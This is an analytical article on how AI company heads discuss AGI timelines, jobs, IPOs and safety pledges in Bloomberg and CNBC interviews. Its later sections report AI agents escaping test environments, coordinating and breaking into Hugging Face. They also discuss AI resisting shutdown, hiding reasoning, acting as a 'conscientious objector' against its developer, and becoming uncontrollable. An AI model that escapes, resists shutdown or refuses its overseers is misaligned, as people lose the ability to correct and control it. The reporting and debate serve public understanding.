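# AI company heads in Bloomberg and CNBC television interviews

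## The interviews, their audience and the limits of comparison

Bloomberg and CNBC are business news networks. Their viewers include fund managers, traders and private shareholders, many of whom watch to help decide what to buy and sell. The heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies appear on both, usually to discuss a deal, a new model or a data centre. Interviewers often then ask how soon AI will match people, what it will do to jobs, how dangerous it is and what governments should do about it. The same executives answer those questions in essays, on podcasts and in front of governments, and their companies address some of them in filings with securities regulators. Comparing the answers is one way to find out whether the message changes when investors are listening.

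### The speakers and what their companies need

Satya Nadella is chairman and chief executive of Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models. Gizmodo still identified him as the division's CEO in August 2026. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues to found Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and is its chief executive.

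Demis Hassabis has changed jobs since his January 2026 interviews. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Suleyman and Shane Legg, and kept running it after Google bought it. In August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind as senior vice president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the move would let Hassabis concentrate on the arrival of very capable AI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of prominent departures. Hassabis was responsible for Google's AI products when he gave the January interviews, but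 he now mostly advises on them.

Microsoft and Alphabet have traded on the stock market for decades and can pay for much of their AI work with money from their other businesses. They mainly need investors to be patient with the spending, while OpenAI and Anthropic need a great deal of new money.

OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion of that, but $35 billion of it is due only if OpenAI meets certain conditions. In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026), a transcript of their joint interview on the morning of the announcement, Altman said he expected OpenAI to need more capital later. In June, Altman was at a Michigan data centre that will cost $45 billion to $50 billion to build and equip, with OpenAI as its main customer.

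Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, then filed to go public. Its president, Daniela Amodei, attributed the decision to the upfront cost of training and running models, according to TechCrunch's *Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The November share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported a further $26 billion from a private placement. Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were set aside for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking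 IPO* (Revell, 2026), so some of the people watching Amodei on CNBC the day trading began had probably just bought shares.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at most of those tasks. Microsoft AI calls its own goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people.

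The speakers define AGI differently, so a date from one of them means little without that speaker's definition. Altman made the same point on CNBC in February when he declined to give a date. The definition also has financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contains a term that depends on reaching AGI, and Sorkin asked whether the Amazon deal had one too. Altman answered that OpenAI no longer signs deals that stop at AGI.

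### The interviews

The table lists the main broadcast interviews in order of date.

| Date | Speaker | Programme and interviewer | Occasion | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Nadella | CNBC, from Davos | World Economic Forum | Live |
| August 2025 | Altman | CNBC, *Squawk Box* | Release of GPT-5 | Live |
| November 2025 | Suleyman | CNBC | The month Microsoft AI announced a superintelligence team | News interview |
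| December 2025 | Suleyman | Bloomberg, Mishal Husain | Weekend interview series | Long-form |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | CNBC, *The Tech Download* | Podcast episode | Long-form |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Bloomberg, Emily Chang | World Economic Forum | On stage |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | CNBC, Joe Kernen, Becky Quick and Andrew Ross Sorkin | World Economic Forum | Live |
| 27 February 2026 | Altman, with Amazon's Andy Jassy | CNBC, *Squawk Box*, Sorkin | Amazon's investment in OpenAI | Live |
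| 1 June 2026 | Altman | CNBC, *Power Lunch*, David Faber | Visit to the Michigan data centre | Live |
| 10 June 2026 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Bloomberg, *The Circuit*, Chang | Profile of Anthropic | Long-form |
| 9 July 2026 | Altman | CNBC, *Squawk on the Street*, Julia Boorstin | Release of GPT-5.6, at the Sun Valley conference | Short broadcast |
| 19 November 2026 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | CNBC, Sorkin | Anthropic's first day on Nasdaq | Market-day interview |

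A live interview is a short conversation, usually held during market hours and tied to a piece of news. A long-form interview runs for half an hour or more, and the broadcaster often edits it before release. For example, Amodei's Davos conversation with three CNBC hosts lasts 12 minutes 40 seconds in the podcast version, Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). Five months later, Chang (2026) interviewed him for nearly 48 minutes in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, and the extended cut, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), runs to 70. According to the extended cut's chapter list (Bloomberg Originals, 2026), Chang covers Amodei's background, the break with OpenAI and a summit in India before reaching enterprise at 10 minutes 45 seconds, less than two minutes short of the CNBC interview's full length.

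Bloomberg's television and online viewers saw different cuts of *Anthropic Co-Founders Dario And Daniela Amodei (Part 1)* (2026), because the television channel put it into a half-hour slot on 13 June.

### The quiet period

US securities law also restricts what a company may say around a share offering. This period is usually called the "quiet period", though the SEC, the US securities regulator, notes that the statutes do not define the phrase. The SEC says the period runs at least from the day a company files its registration statement, the document describing the offering, until SEC staff declare it effective.

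The law restricts "offers" but does not require silence. A company may not make written offers of its shares until it has filed a prospectus with a price range (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). Regulators read "offer" broadly enough to include optimistic remarks about how fast the business is growing, because such remarks could interest investors in the shares before they can read the vetted figures. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". Under rules in force since December 2005, the SEC classes a television broadcast as a written communication, even though the remarks are spoken.

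Anthropic's IPO is an example. The company filed confidentially at the start of June 2026, and Faber told Altman about it on air on 1 June. It published its prospectus on 26 October, the same day that *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) appeared. It set a price range on 10 November, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Trading began on 19 November.

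Amodei kept speaking publicly throughout. Bloomberg released the *Circuit* episode nine days after Faber's remark, though Chang may have recorded it earlier. In September, after the confidential filing, Amodei discussed the risks of AI in a television interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 13 November he spoke with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, in a livestream. This was three days after the price range, a stage at which the law gives a company more room to promote its shares. *The making of Anthropic*, an online index of Amodei's interviews, lists the conversation with Dimon alongside a video made for investors.

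The quiet period cannot explain why Amodei would say less about danger, because warnings don't usually promote a product, although talk of enormous power can also make one look impressive. It could explain caution about revenue and growth. Altman's answers about a stock-market listing are harder to interpret. In February he gave Sorkin a full paragraph on the pros and cons. In July, when Boorstin asked whether OpenAI would list that year, he said "I don't know." Legal advice might account for the difference, or he might not have decided.

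### Who chose the subject

What executives talk about on television depends heavily on what the interviewer asks. CNBC published full transcripts of Altman's three interviews of 2026, so the questions can be counted. In the table below, a question is any turn in which the interviewer asks Altman for an answer, with or without a question mark. Remarks, interruptions and half-sentences do not count, and a two-part question goes under the topic of its first part. "Business" covers money, customers, rivals, contracts and data centres. "Jobs" includes the wider effects on society, and "regulation" includes any dealings with government.

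| Interview | Business | Product | Jobs | Safety | Regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February, Sorkin | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 June, Faber | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 9 July, Boorstin | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| All three | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 40 |

Business and product together account for 29 of the 40 questions. Jassy took another seven in February, six about business and one about jobs. Some of the sorting is debatable, particularly between business and product, because a question about the new model's efficiency could go in either column. The safety column is less debatable, and its only entry is Boorstin's question about whether the government's tests of GPT-5.6 had led OpenAI to add safeguards. The February question about how far off AGI is is counted as business because Sorkin began with the contract term.

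Altman says little about danger on CNBC partly because hardly anyone there asks about it. That can't be the only reason, because guests can raise subjects themselves. On 1 June, Faber remarked that America was in a race with China, and Altman responded by bringing up the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The questions also follow the news. CNBC asked Altman no questions about regulation in June and five in July. Between the two interviews, a government review had delayed GPT-5.6 by a couple of weeks, according to Boorstin (CNBC, 2026). Someone comparing only Altman's answers might conclude that OpenAI had started campaigning on regulation, when he was answering Boorstin's questions about it.

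### What the comparison cannot settle

Intervening events complicate any comparison across months. Between Amodei's January and November appearances on CNBC, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly criticised the safety practices of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei then published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, as ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts. Anthropic also went public and was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The audience was much the same for both interviews, but any of these events could explain a change in tone between them.

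CNBC split the July interview into three clips for its website. Their titles cover the new model's efficiency, Chinese open-source models and the possible share listing, but not regulation, which took up nearly a third of the questions. The June interview became four clips, on demand for coding models, layoffs, public anxiety and data centres in space, and again no title mentions losing control of AI. Altman comes across as more commercial in the clips than in the transcripts.

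CNBC labels its transcripts unofficial, and they contain obvious errors. In the June transcript, for example, Altman praises "codecs", evidently meaning Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (CNBC, 2026). Any argument that depends on a single word therefore needs to be checked against the video.

These interviews are not a random sample of what the five say in public. Altman's three CNBC appearances in 2026 coincided with a funding deal, a data-centre visit and a product launch, all of which OpenAI had reason to publicise. Executives with bad news or nothing to promote may well stay away, and no one can count the invitations they turned down. The sample also contains much less material on Nadella than on Altman, so it supports firmer judgements about Altman.

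Finally, an interview is a different kind of statement from a securities filing, even when both are aimed at investors. Many people, including lawyers, work on a prospectus, and it must contain a "risk factors" section telling investors what could go wrong. Because leaving out a serious risk can expose the company to lawsuits, it has a reason to list every risk, however remote. A guest on live television has a few seconds to answer and a strong incentive to sound confident. A filing would therefore probably be gloomier than an interview even if the executive believed the same thing on both occasions.

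## Forecasts of AGI, AI assistants and jobs

Forecasts are easier to compare than most of what executives say on television because nearly all of them name or imply a date. Speakers usually count from the day of the interview, so someone who says "five years" in January of two consecutive years appears to repeat the same forecast but has moved the date a year later. This section therefore converts forecasts to calendar years where the wording allows it.

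### Altman and the word "AGI"

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the hosts of *Squawk Box* asked Altman whether it brought the world closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he answered, according to CNBC. He said that definitions vary, and that even a practical one, such as AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, is problematic because work keeps changing.

Seven months earlier he had been far more definite. In a January 2025 blog post quoted by TIME, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim for superintelligence. In a written interview with Bloomberg that same month, he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. He also admitted there that his earlier date of 2025 had been "totally random", as an NDTV opinion column pointed out.

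Side by side, these statements look like a retreat. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) wrote that talk of AGI had generally cooled and named the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 as one of the main causes. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told her he thought Altman was disowning the term to avoid regulation, and that AI leaders found it smarter to discuss AGI privately with their investors.

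Altman had complained about the term "AGI" well before GPT-5. In a talk in November 2024 he said that asking whether a system is AGI had become too coarse a question, and that OpenAI preferred to describe progress in levels. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" in the same Bloomberg interview as the Trump-term forecast, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. On CNBC he repeated the complaint without giving a date. CNBC's question was also about one particular model, and Altman has conceded that GPT-5 doesn't meet his own definition of AGI because it can't keep learning by itself. It is hard to tell from his answer whether he was being candid or saying what suited OpenAI commercially.

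He remained optimistic about progress. On *Squawk Box* he described a "continuing exponential" in what models can do. The next month he told the German newspaper Die Welt that in "another couple of years", or by roughly late 2027, AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond human reach, which would start to feel like superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In a September 2024 essay he had said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and three thousand days from then is December 2032. The comparison is loose, since "a few" could mean two, but his date for superintelligence had probably moved closer by the time he was supposedly backing away from AGI, the easier goal.

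In February 2026, Altman declined on CNBC to give a date for AGI. In July he said on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast for investors, that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese-language account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In December he said on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that he set no deadline and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

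So Altman kept the forecast but became less willing to give a year for it. Tegmark's theory fits this record poorly, because Altman kept saying on public podcasts that very capable AI was close.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may explain more. TIME reported in January 2025 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI by $100 billion in profits for early investors, and OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to declare that it had been reached. Goldman reported that in August 2025, the month of the CNBC interview, Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause, which made it a bad time for Altman to speculate about AGI on live television.

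By September 2026 the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in the contract, and OpenAI used it more freely. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era," according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman pointed out that the contractual trigger was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Astra was also a stronger model than GPT-5, so the contract doesn't fully explain the change.

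### Hassabis's dates

In 2026, Hassabis gave several dates for AGI. His January estimates come from CNBC's description of its podcast episode and from Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a third-party summary of the Bloomberg interview. McDowell (2026) published Hassabis's conversation at Stanford. Its automatic transcript reads "20, 30 plus or minus a year", evidently meaning 2030. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported his latest estimate.

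| Date | Setting | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | CNBC podcast | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| January 2026 | Bloomberg, at Davos | 50% chance by 2030 | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| June 2026 (published) | Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Press report | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Taken literally, Hassabis's two January forecasts conflict, because someone who gives AGI even odds by the end of 2030 can't also believe that it will take until at least 2031. He had probably been repeating "five to ten years" as a round number for a while. CNBC described him as "still" seeing that window, and if he had started counting in 2025, it would open in 2030, which nearly removes the conflict. A difference in audience doesn't explain the mismatch, since *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level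 intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he used both figures at Davos in the same week.

The October estimate is a real change, since all of it falls before the start of the range he gave on CNBC. The change is more striking given his definition of AGI, which requires a system to have every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January he called existing systems "nowhere near" that. He said they couldn't keep learning after training, couldn't come up with good hypotheses and were inconsistent from one task to the next. Fixing this might take fewer than five further breakthroughs.

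At Stanford he said he had grown more confident because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had become useful in people's work during 2026, and because several things he had expected later had already arrived. He was still running Google DeepMind at the time, so his move to a more advisory job in August doesn't explain the earlier dates.

Amodei's dates are earlier still, though he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". Goldman reported that he thought it could arrive by 2027. At Davos he said models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, or by January 2028. He and Hassabis were about three years apart at the start of 2026. By October the gap had shrunk to one or two years, mostly because Hassabis had moved his forecast earlier.

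### Suleyman on agents and office work

In a December 2025 Bloomberg interview with Mishal Husain, Suleyman made a checkable forecast about Copilot Actions, a feature of Microsoft's AI assistant that shops and books for the user by typing and clicking in a web browser. He said it was "magical" when it worked but sometimes bought the wrong thing. Microsoft had not yet released it generally, and Husain couldn't get it in her region. Suleyman expected it to work within six or twelve months, or eighteen at worst, which means between June 2026 and June 2027. When Husain asked whether she could be buying her Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later, he called that "highly likely".

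The earliest date in that range has passed. On 1 June 2026 Altman, who sells a competing product, told CNBC that people still sent an AI a request and got an answer back, and that assistants working constantly in the background would come "very soon". *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in late July he still described persistent agents as the next stage after chatbots and coding agents. An assistant that runs constantly is harder to build than one that can buy a scarf, so Altman's remarks are only indirect evidence against Suleyman's forecast.

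The Christmas forecast falls due this month, and the worst-case date is half a year away. Whether it counts as correct will depend on how strictly one reads "autonomous". Suleyman reassured Husain that Copilot Actions always asks permission before its next step, which leaves the shopper doing a good part of the work. But Husain didn't specify Copilot, so a rival's agent would also satisfy the prediction.

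His forecasts about work are harder to reconcile. He told Husain that machines would inevitably become more capable than people at most work in the next 20 or 30 years, adding that it "might come much sooner". Two months later he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within a year to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. The two statements are compatible, because most work includes jobs not mainly done at a computer, such as plumbing and nursing, and 20 or 30 years was an outer limit. But they suggest very different timelines for automating an accountant's work, and he made both to a business audience.

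In an interview published on 8 June 2026, Suleyman said that superintelligence was near but that AI would redefine jobs, not eliminate them, according to *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca* (Llopart, 2026). *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) treated this as a reversal of his 18-month claim from February, and it is at least a large softening. A company can automate many of an accountant's tasks and keep the accountant, but people who heard the February claim could hardly have guessed that he meant this.

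It is harder to tell whether "near" was a new forecast. In December he had expected AI that sets its own goals, improves its own code and acts autonomously to start emerging within five years, or perhaps ten. But at the time he used "superintelligence" to mean a system better than all humans combined at every task.

By December 2026 he had become more cautious, telling a *Fortune* conference that models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this slightly roomier than the February forecast. The latest date has moved from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The claim is also weaker, because a model can outperform people at a task long before employers hand the task over.

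"Certainly" is a strong word for Suleyman. In January 2025, TIME quoted him as saying that the uncertainty about whether current hardware could support AGI was so high that categorical declarations felt "over the top". He was talking about a broader ability that includes robotics, which may be why he was willing to be categorical about office work.

### Nadella's growth test

Nadella has mostly avoided giving dates for AGI. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticized companies for announcing their own AGI milestones, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models, and a company can tune a model to score well on them without making it much more useful. Nadella proposed judging progress by economic growth instead. Developed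 countries were growing at about 2% a year, and he would expect 5% to 10% from a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Nadella's test is sensible in that no AI company can pass it by training on the answers. But Altman argued in December 2026 that AI makes things so much cheaper that GDP might fall while people's lives improve a great deal. If he is right, Nadella's measure could show nothing unusual even after AGI had arrived. Nadella's position also suited Microsoft, given the AGI clause then in its contract with OpenAI.

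His tone on spending did vary with the setting. In January 2025 he told CNBC from Davos that he was "good for my $80 billion", the amount Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres that fiscal year. A month later he told Patel that he expected a glut of computing capacity because companies and countries were building so much. He looked forward to leasing it cheaply in 2027 and 2028, and warned against building first and hoping customers would follow.

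A company can afford its own data centres and still think that others are overbuilding, so these remarks are consistent. But an investor in the companies doing the building would have learned more from the podcast, because CNBC had asked whether the money existed, not whether the industry needed so many data centres.

Altman has not reported a glut so far. He told CNBC in June 2026 that the price of using models was falling more slowly than demand was rising. A month later, he said on *Invest Like the Best* that OpenAI's worry in early 2025 that revenue might not keep up with its computing purchases now sounded absurd. He is not a neutral source on demand for data centres, and the years Nadella named have not begun.

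### What AI will do to jobs

In a television interview on 1 June 2026, Faber reminded Altman that OpenAI had introduced a model, which Faber recalled as GPT-5.2, by saying that it outperformed professionals across 44 occupations. Altman said he wished the company had claimed that it outperformed them "at small tasks in 44 occupations". Most jobs also involve deciding which small tasks to do and checking that they fit together, and Altman said models were still poor at supervising long, complex work.

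Altman had also become more hopeful about employment, though he began his answer by saying he wasn't sure. He said that the companies he knew that had adopted AI most were hiring most, while those blaming AI for layoffs tended to use it least. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fast-growing companies hire a lot and tend to buy new tools early. The pattern could therefore appear even if AI reduced the number of workers needed to produce the same output.

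He gave other audiences much the same message that summer. In the July interview that 茄子 summarised, he said people would be busier in a world with superintelligence. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He included himself, since he still worked through his email and to-do lists by hand when he could have used OpenAI's own tools, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). His optimism about jobs was therefore not put on for CNBC, although he had a reason to sound reassuring in June, when he was standing in a data centre and Faber was asking him about public opposition to them.

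Amodei's forecasts are the bleakest. Kahn reports that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, or by January 2031. On Bloomberg the same week, Hassabis responded to a narrower version of the second forecast, in which AI eliminates half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs in that time. The difference is large because junior posts are only a fraction of office work. Either Amodei or the reporting may have dropped "entry-level". The developer forecast, which runs to January 2027, is hard to reconcile with Altman's observation that the heaviest users of AI coding tools are still hiring.

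Hassabis thought the job losses would take "a lot longer". According to Stellar Moments, he argued that an employer can delegate a task to AI only if the AI handles all of it reliably. A system that gets 95% of a task right still needs someone to find and fix the other 5%, so it assists a worker without replacing them. He called this uneven ability "jagged intelligence". Five months later on CNBC, Altman said he had underestimated how "jagged" models would be.

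Hassabis's January argument for why jobs will survive applies only while models are unreliable. In October he forecast AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities before the end of 2029, which is within Amodei's five years. That forecast undercuts his argument unless he thinks employers will be slow to use such AI.

At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers, whom he didn't name, were "way too certain", and he suggested that the public might be sensing ulterior motives such as raising money. Altman told Faber that people hear the industry saying AI companies may destroy all the jobs and become the most valuable companies in the world, which he called "a terrible message". But a forecast of mass unemployment could help those companies raise money, because investors can also read it as an estimate of how large the market could be if employers spent on AI what they no longer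 paid in wages.

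## The dangers of AI and promises to stop

If AI arrives as quickly as these executives expect, they will have to decide what to do with a system they may be unable to control. In his December 2025 interview with Husain, Suleyman said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He thought everyone should agree with this position, but considered it novel in the industry.

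### What Suleyman promised

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) opened by reporting that Suleyman had pledged to halt the work if it posed a threat to people. His actual promise was stronger, because it required Microsoft to stop unless it had proof of safety. The paraphrase would let the company continue until someone found a threat.

A month before the interview, Suleyman wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety. Taken literally, then, the pledge already forbids Microsoft from building anything that could escape its control. In practice, what it forbids depends on who decides which systems could escape.

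Suleyman didn't name anyone. He told Husain that three abilities would make AI riskier: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. He proposed caution, audits, more contact with governments and public declarations of how close the industry was, but did not say that any of the three abilities would stop the work. The essay asks "who makes that assessment?" but doesn't answer.

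The promise also weakened during the interview. Husain asked whether he meant that he wouldn't *release* a superintelligence tool until he was confident it could be controlled. "Yeah, I think that's right," he said, calling containment and alignment (making a system's aims match people's) "red lines". Confidence is a weaker standard than proof, and a ban on release would still let Microsoft build the system, which could escape control during testing.

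The essay contains no explicit promise to halt. Suleyman wrote there that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". It would begin with systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and restrict their autonomy, which he hoped would make them easier to contain. He told Husain, however, that Microsoft could now work on methods that might exceed human performance at all tasks. The Bloomberg interview therefore contained both a firmer promise and a riskier plan than the essay.

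Caution also suited Microsoft commercially. Suleyman linked it to the company's reputation, noting that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index used its email and office software. Microsoft gave up little by making the promise, because until a few weeks earlier its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI or superintelligence independently. It would give up more by keeping the promise if it got close to superintelligence while less careful rivals kept going, a problem the essay acknowledges. The promise also covers only what Microsoft develops, and the company has a licence to everything OpenAI builds until 2032.

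Husain asked how much anyone could trust such assurances. He pointed out that Microsoft had first said it had no evidence that the Israeli government was breaking its terms of service, but later disabled some services for Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that they might be supporting mass surveillance. Suleyman said he was grateful for the reporting. The episode is a good argument against leaving the decision to stop to Microsoft alone, since outsiders found a problem the company had missed.

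### Microsoft's draft code

Suleyman did not point Husain to any policy or contract that would hold Microsoft to the pledge. The closest Microsoft came was a 37-page draft code of conduct, published on 14 September 2026. It is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

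Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Both rules would help a company that had decided to stop, but neither specifies when Microsoft must stop. The code was also a draft, so Microsoft could still change it.

By then Suleyman's view of the danger had changed. In December he had seen no sign of AI operating autonomously. Nine months later he told *Fortune* that models could write flawless code and breach computer systems. In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), he called on laboratories to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models were. He had told Husain that the industry should do roughly this as the three abilities approached.

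He still could not say who should judge. He told Herrera that laboratories had discussed outside evaluators for years, but that finding a neutral one remained an obstacle. Two days earlier, Amodei had gone further and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic to check its safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators with that access could at least tell the public if a company broke a promise.

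Suleyman was also unwilling to put a number on the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10%. Suleyman called this "not really a helpful frame".

### Consciousness and control

Suleyman thinks that an AI that believes it might be conscious would be harder to control. In August 2025 he published the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, and that autumn he discussed consciousness with CNBC at a conference in Houston. He said research into whether AI is conscious was absurd because models are not conscious "and they can't be", according to CNBC's *Microsoft AI chief says only biological beings can be conscious*. He argued that people have rights because they can suffer, that they suffer because they have a pain network and want to avoid pain, and that a model only simulates this.

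CNBC linked Suleyman's view to biological naturalism, the philosopher John Searle's theory that consciousness depends on processes in a living brain. If Searle is right, Suleyman's conclusion about today's AI follows. But Suleyman also said that the science of detecting consciousness was in its infancy, so his "can't" is hard to justify. It also makes his objection to the research odd, because research is how anyone would find out whether he is right.

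He was more careful in print. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published on 16 September 2026, he still said flatly that AIs are not conscious, but he called consciousness "very likely biological" and conceded that the science was not settled. The format may explain the difference, since an essay has more room for qualifications than a short answer at a conference.

In the essay, Suleyman criticized the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which describes questions about Claude's moral status and consciousness as "deeply uncertain". He argued that Claude then repeats this uncertainty to users, who take it as a sign of an inner life even though it came from Anthropic's training. He is right that such answers are poor evidence of consciousness, but denials from a model trained to deny being conscious would be equally uninformative.

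Suleyman says any system more capable than humanity would be difficult to control. If developers also train it to think it may deserve rights, he says, it could act as though people were unjustly confining it, and controlling it "may well be impossible". This argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He also objected to a passage inviting Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help Anthropic, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

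His main example is an incident in July in which AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. As far as he says, they had no such belief, so the incident shows that control can fail, but not whether ideas of moral status make failure more likely. Testing that would mean training otherwise identical models with and without those ideas and comparing how they behave.

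Anthropic argues for its approach in its constitution, which Suleyman quotes. The company says it isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman's statement that the science is unsettled partly supports this position. They disagree about what to do given the uncertainty. Anthropic worries about mistreating an AI that can suffer, while Suleyman worries more about losing control of one that can't.

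Anthropic did not change its approach after the essay. In October it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude, effective 12 November. Elgan (2026) reported in *Is AI conscious?* that the company said the rule was meant only for extreme cases and did not cover ordinary frustration or testing.

Suleyman has commercial interests on both sides of this dispute. Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, but Constantin notes that in June Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models. His argument about consciousness can't have come from that dispute over costs, because he had been making it since at least 2025.

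"You should be afraid by it," he told CNBC in Houston, adding that the fear was healthy. In the same interview he repeated a promise that Microsoft would not build chatbots for erotica. Anyone with access to Copilot can check whether Microsoft is keeping that promise, but they cannot check the pledge he gave Husain that December.

### Altman from June to September 2026

Altman's two CNBC interviews that summer seem to contradict each other. On 1 June, when Faber brought up the race with China, Altman replied that competing for economic benefits was fine, but that countries should not treat AI as a race in cybersecurity, biosecurity or keeping control of AI systems. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which countries with very different politics cooperate on nuclear risks.

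Faber objected that the world was not there yet. Altman partly agreed, saying AI was still "mostly an economic story". But he said the potential risks had grown in recent months, and that leading companies and governments had begun to recognise a category of danger they had to treat differently. CNBC published the exchange in full.

On CNBC on 9 July, Boorstin asked whether OpenAI and its rivals should expect delays to future releases. Altman answered that there had been "too much talk about all the negativity" and that most of it had not come true in the way the industry had predicted. When Boorstin asked whether he meant job losses, Altman said he also meant the harm that using the technology could do. He partly credited the industry's work on alignment and safeguards, and said a lot of work remained.

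The two answers are compatible, because in June he was describing the risk of future harm and in July the harm so far. His emphasis probably changed more because of the questions and the occasion than because of the audience. Faber had brought up an international race, while Boorstin was asking about delays on the day OpenAI made a delayed model generally available.

Altman's July argument is little reassurance about the dangers he listed in June. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, especially while models are becoming more capable. And if safeguards are part of the reason things have gone well, some of the talk he complained about may have helped by persuading companies to build them.

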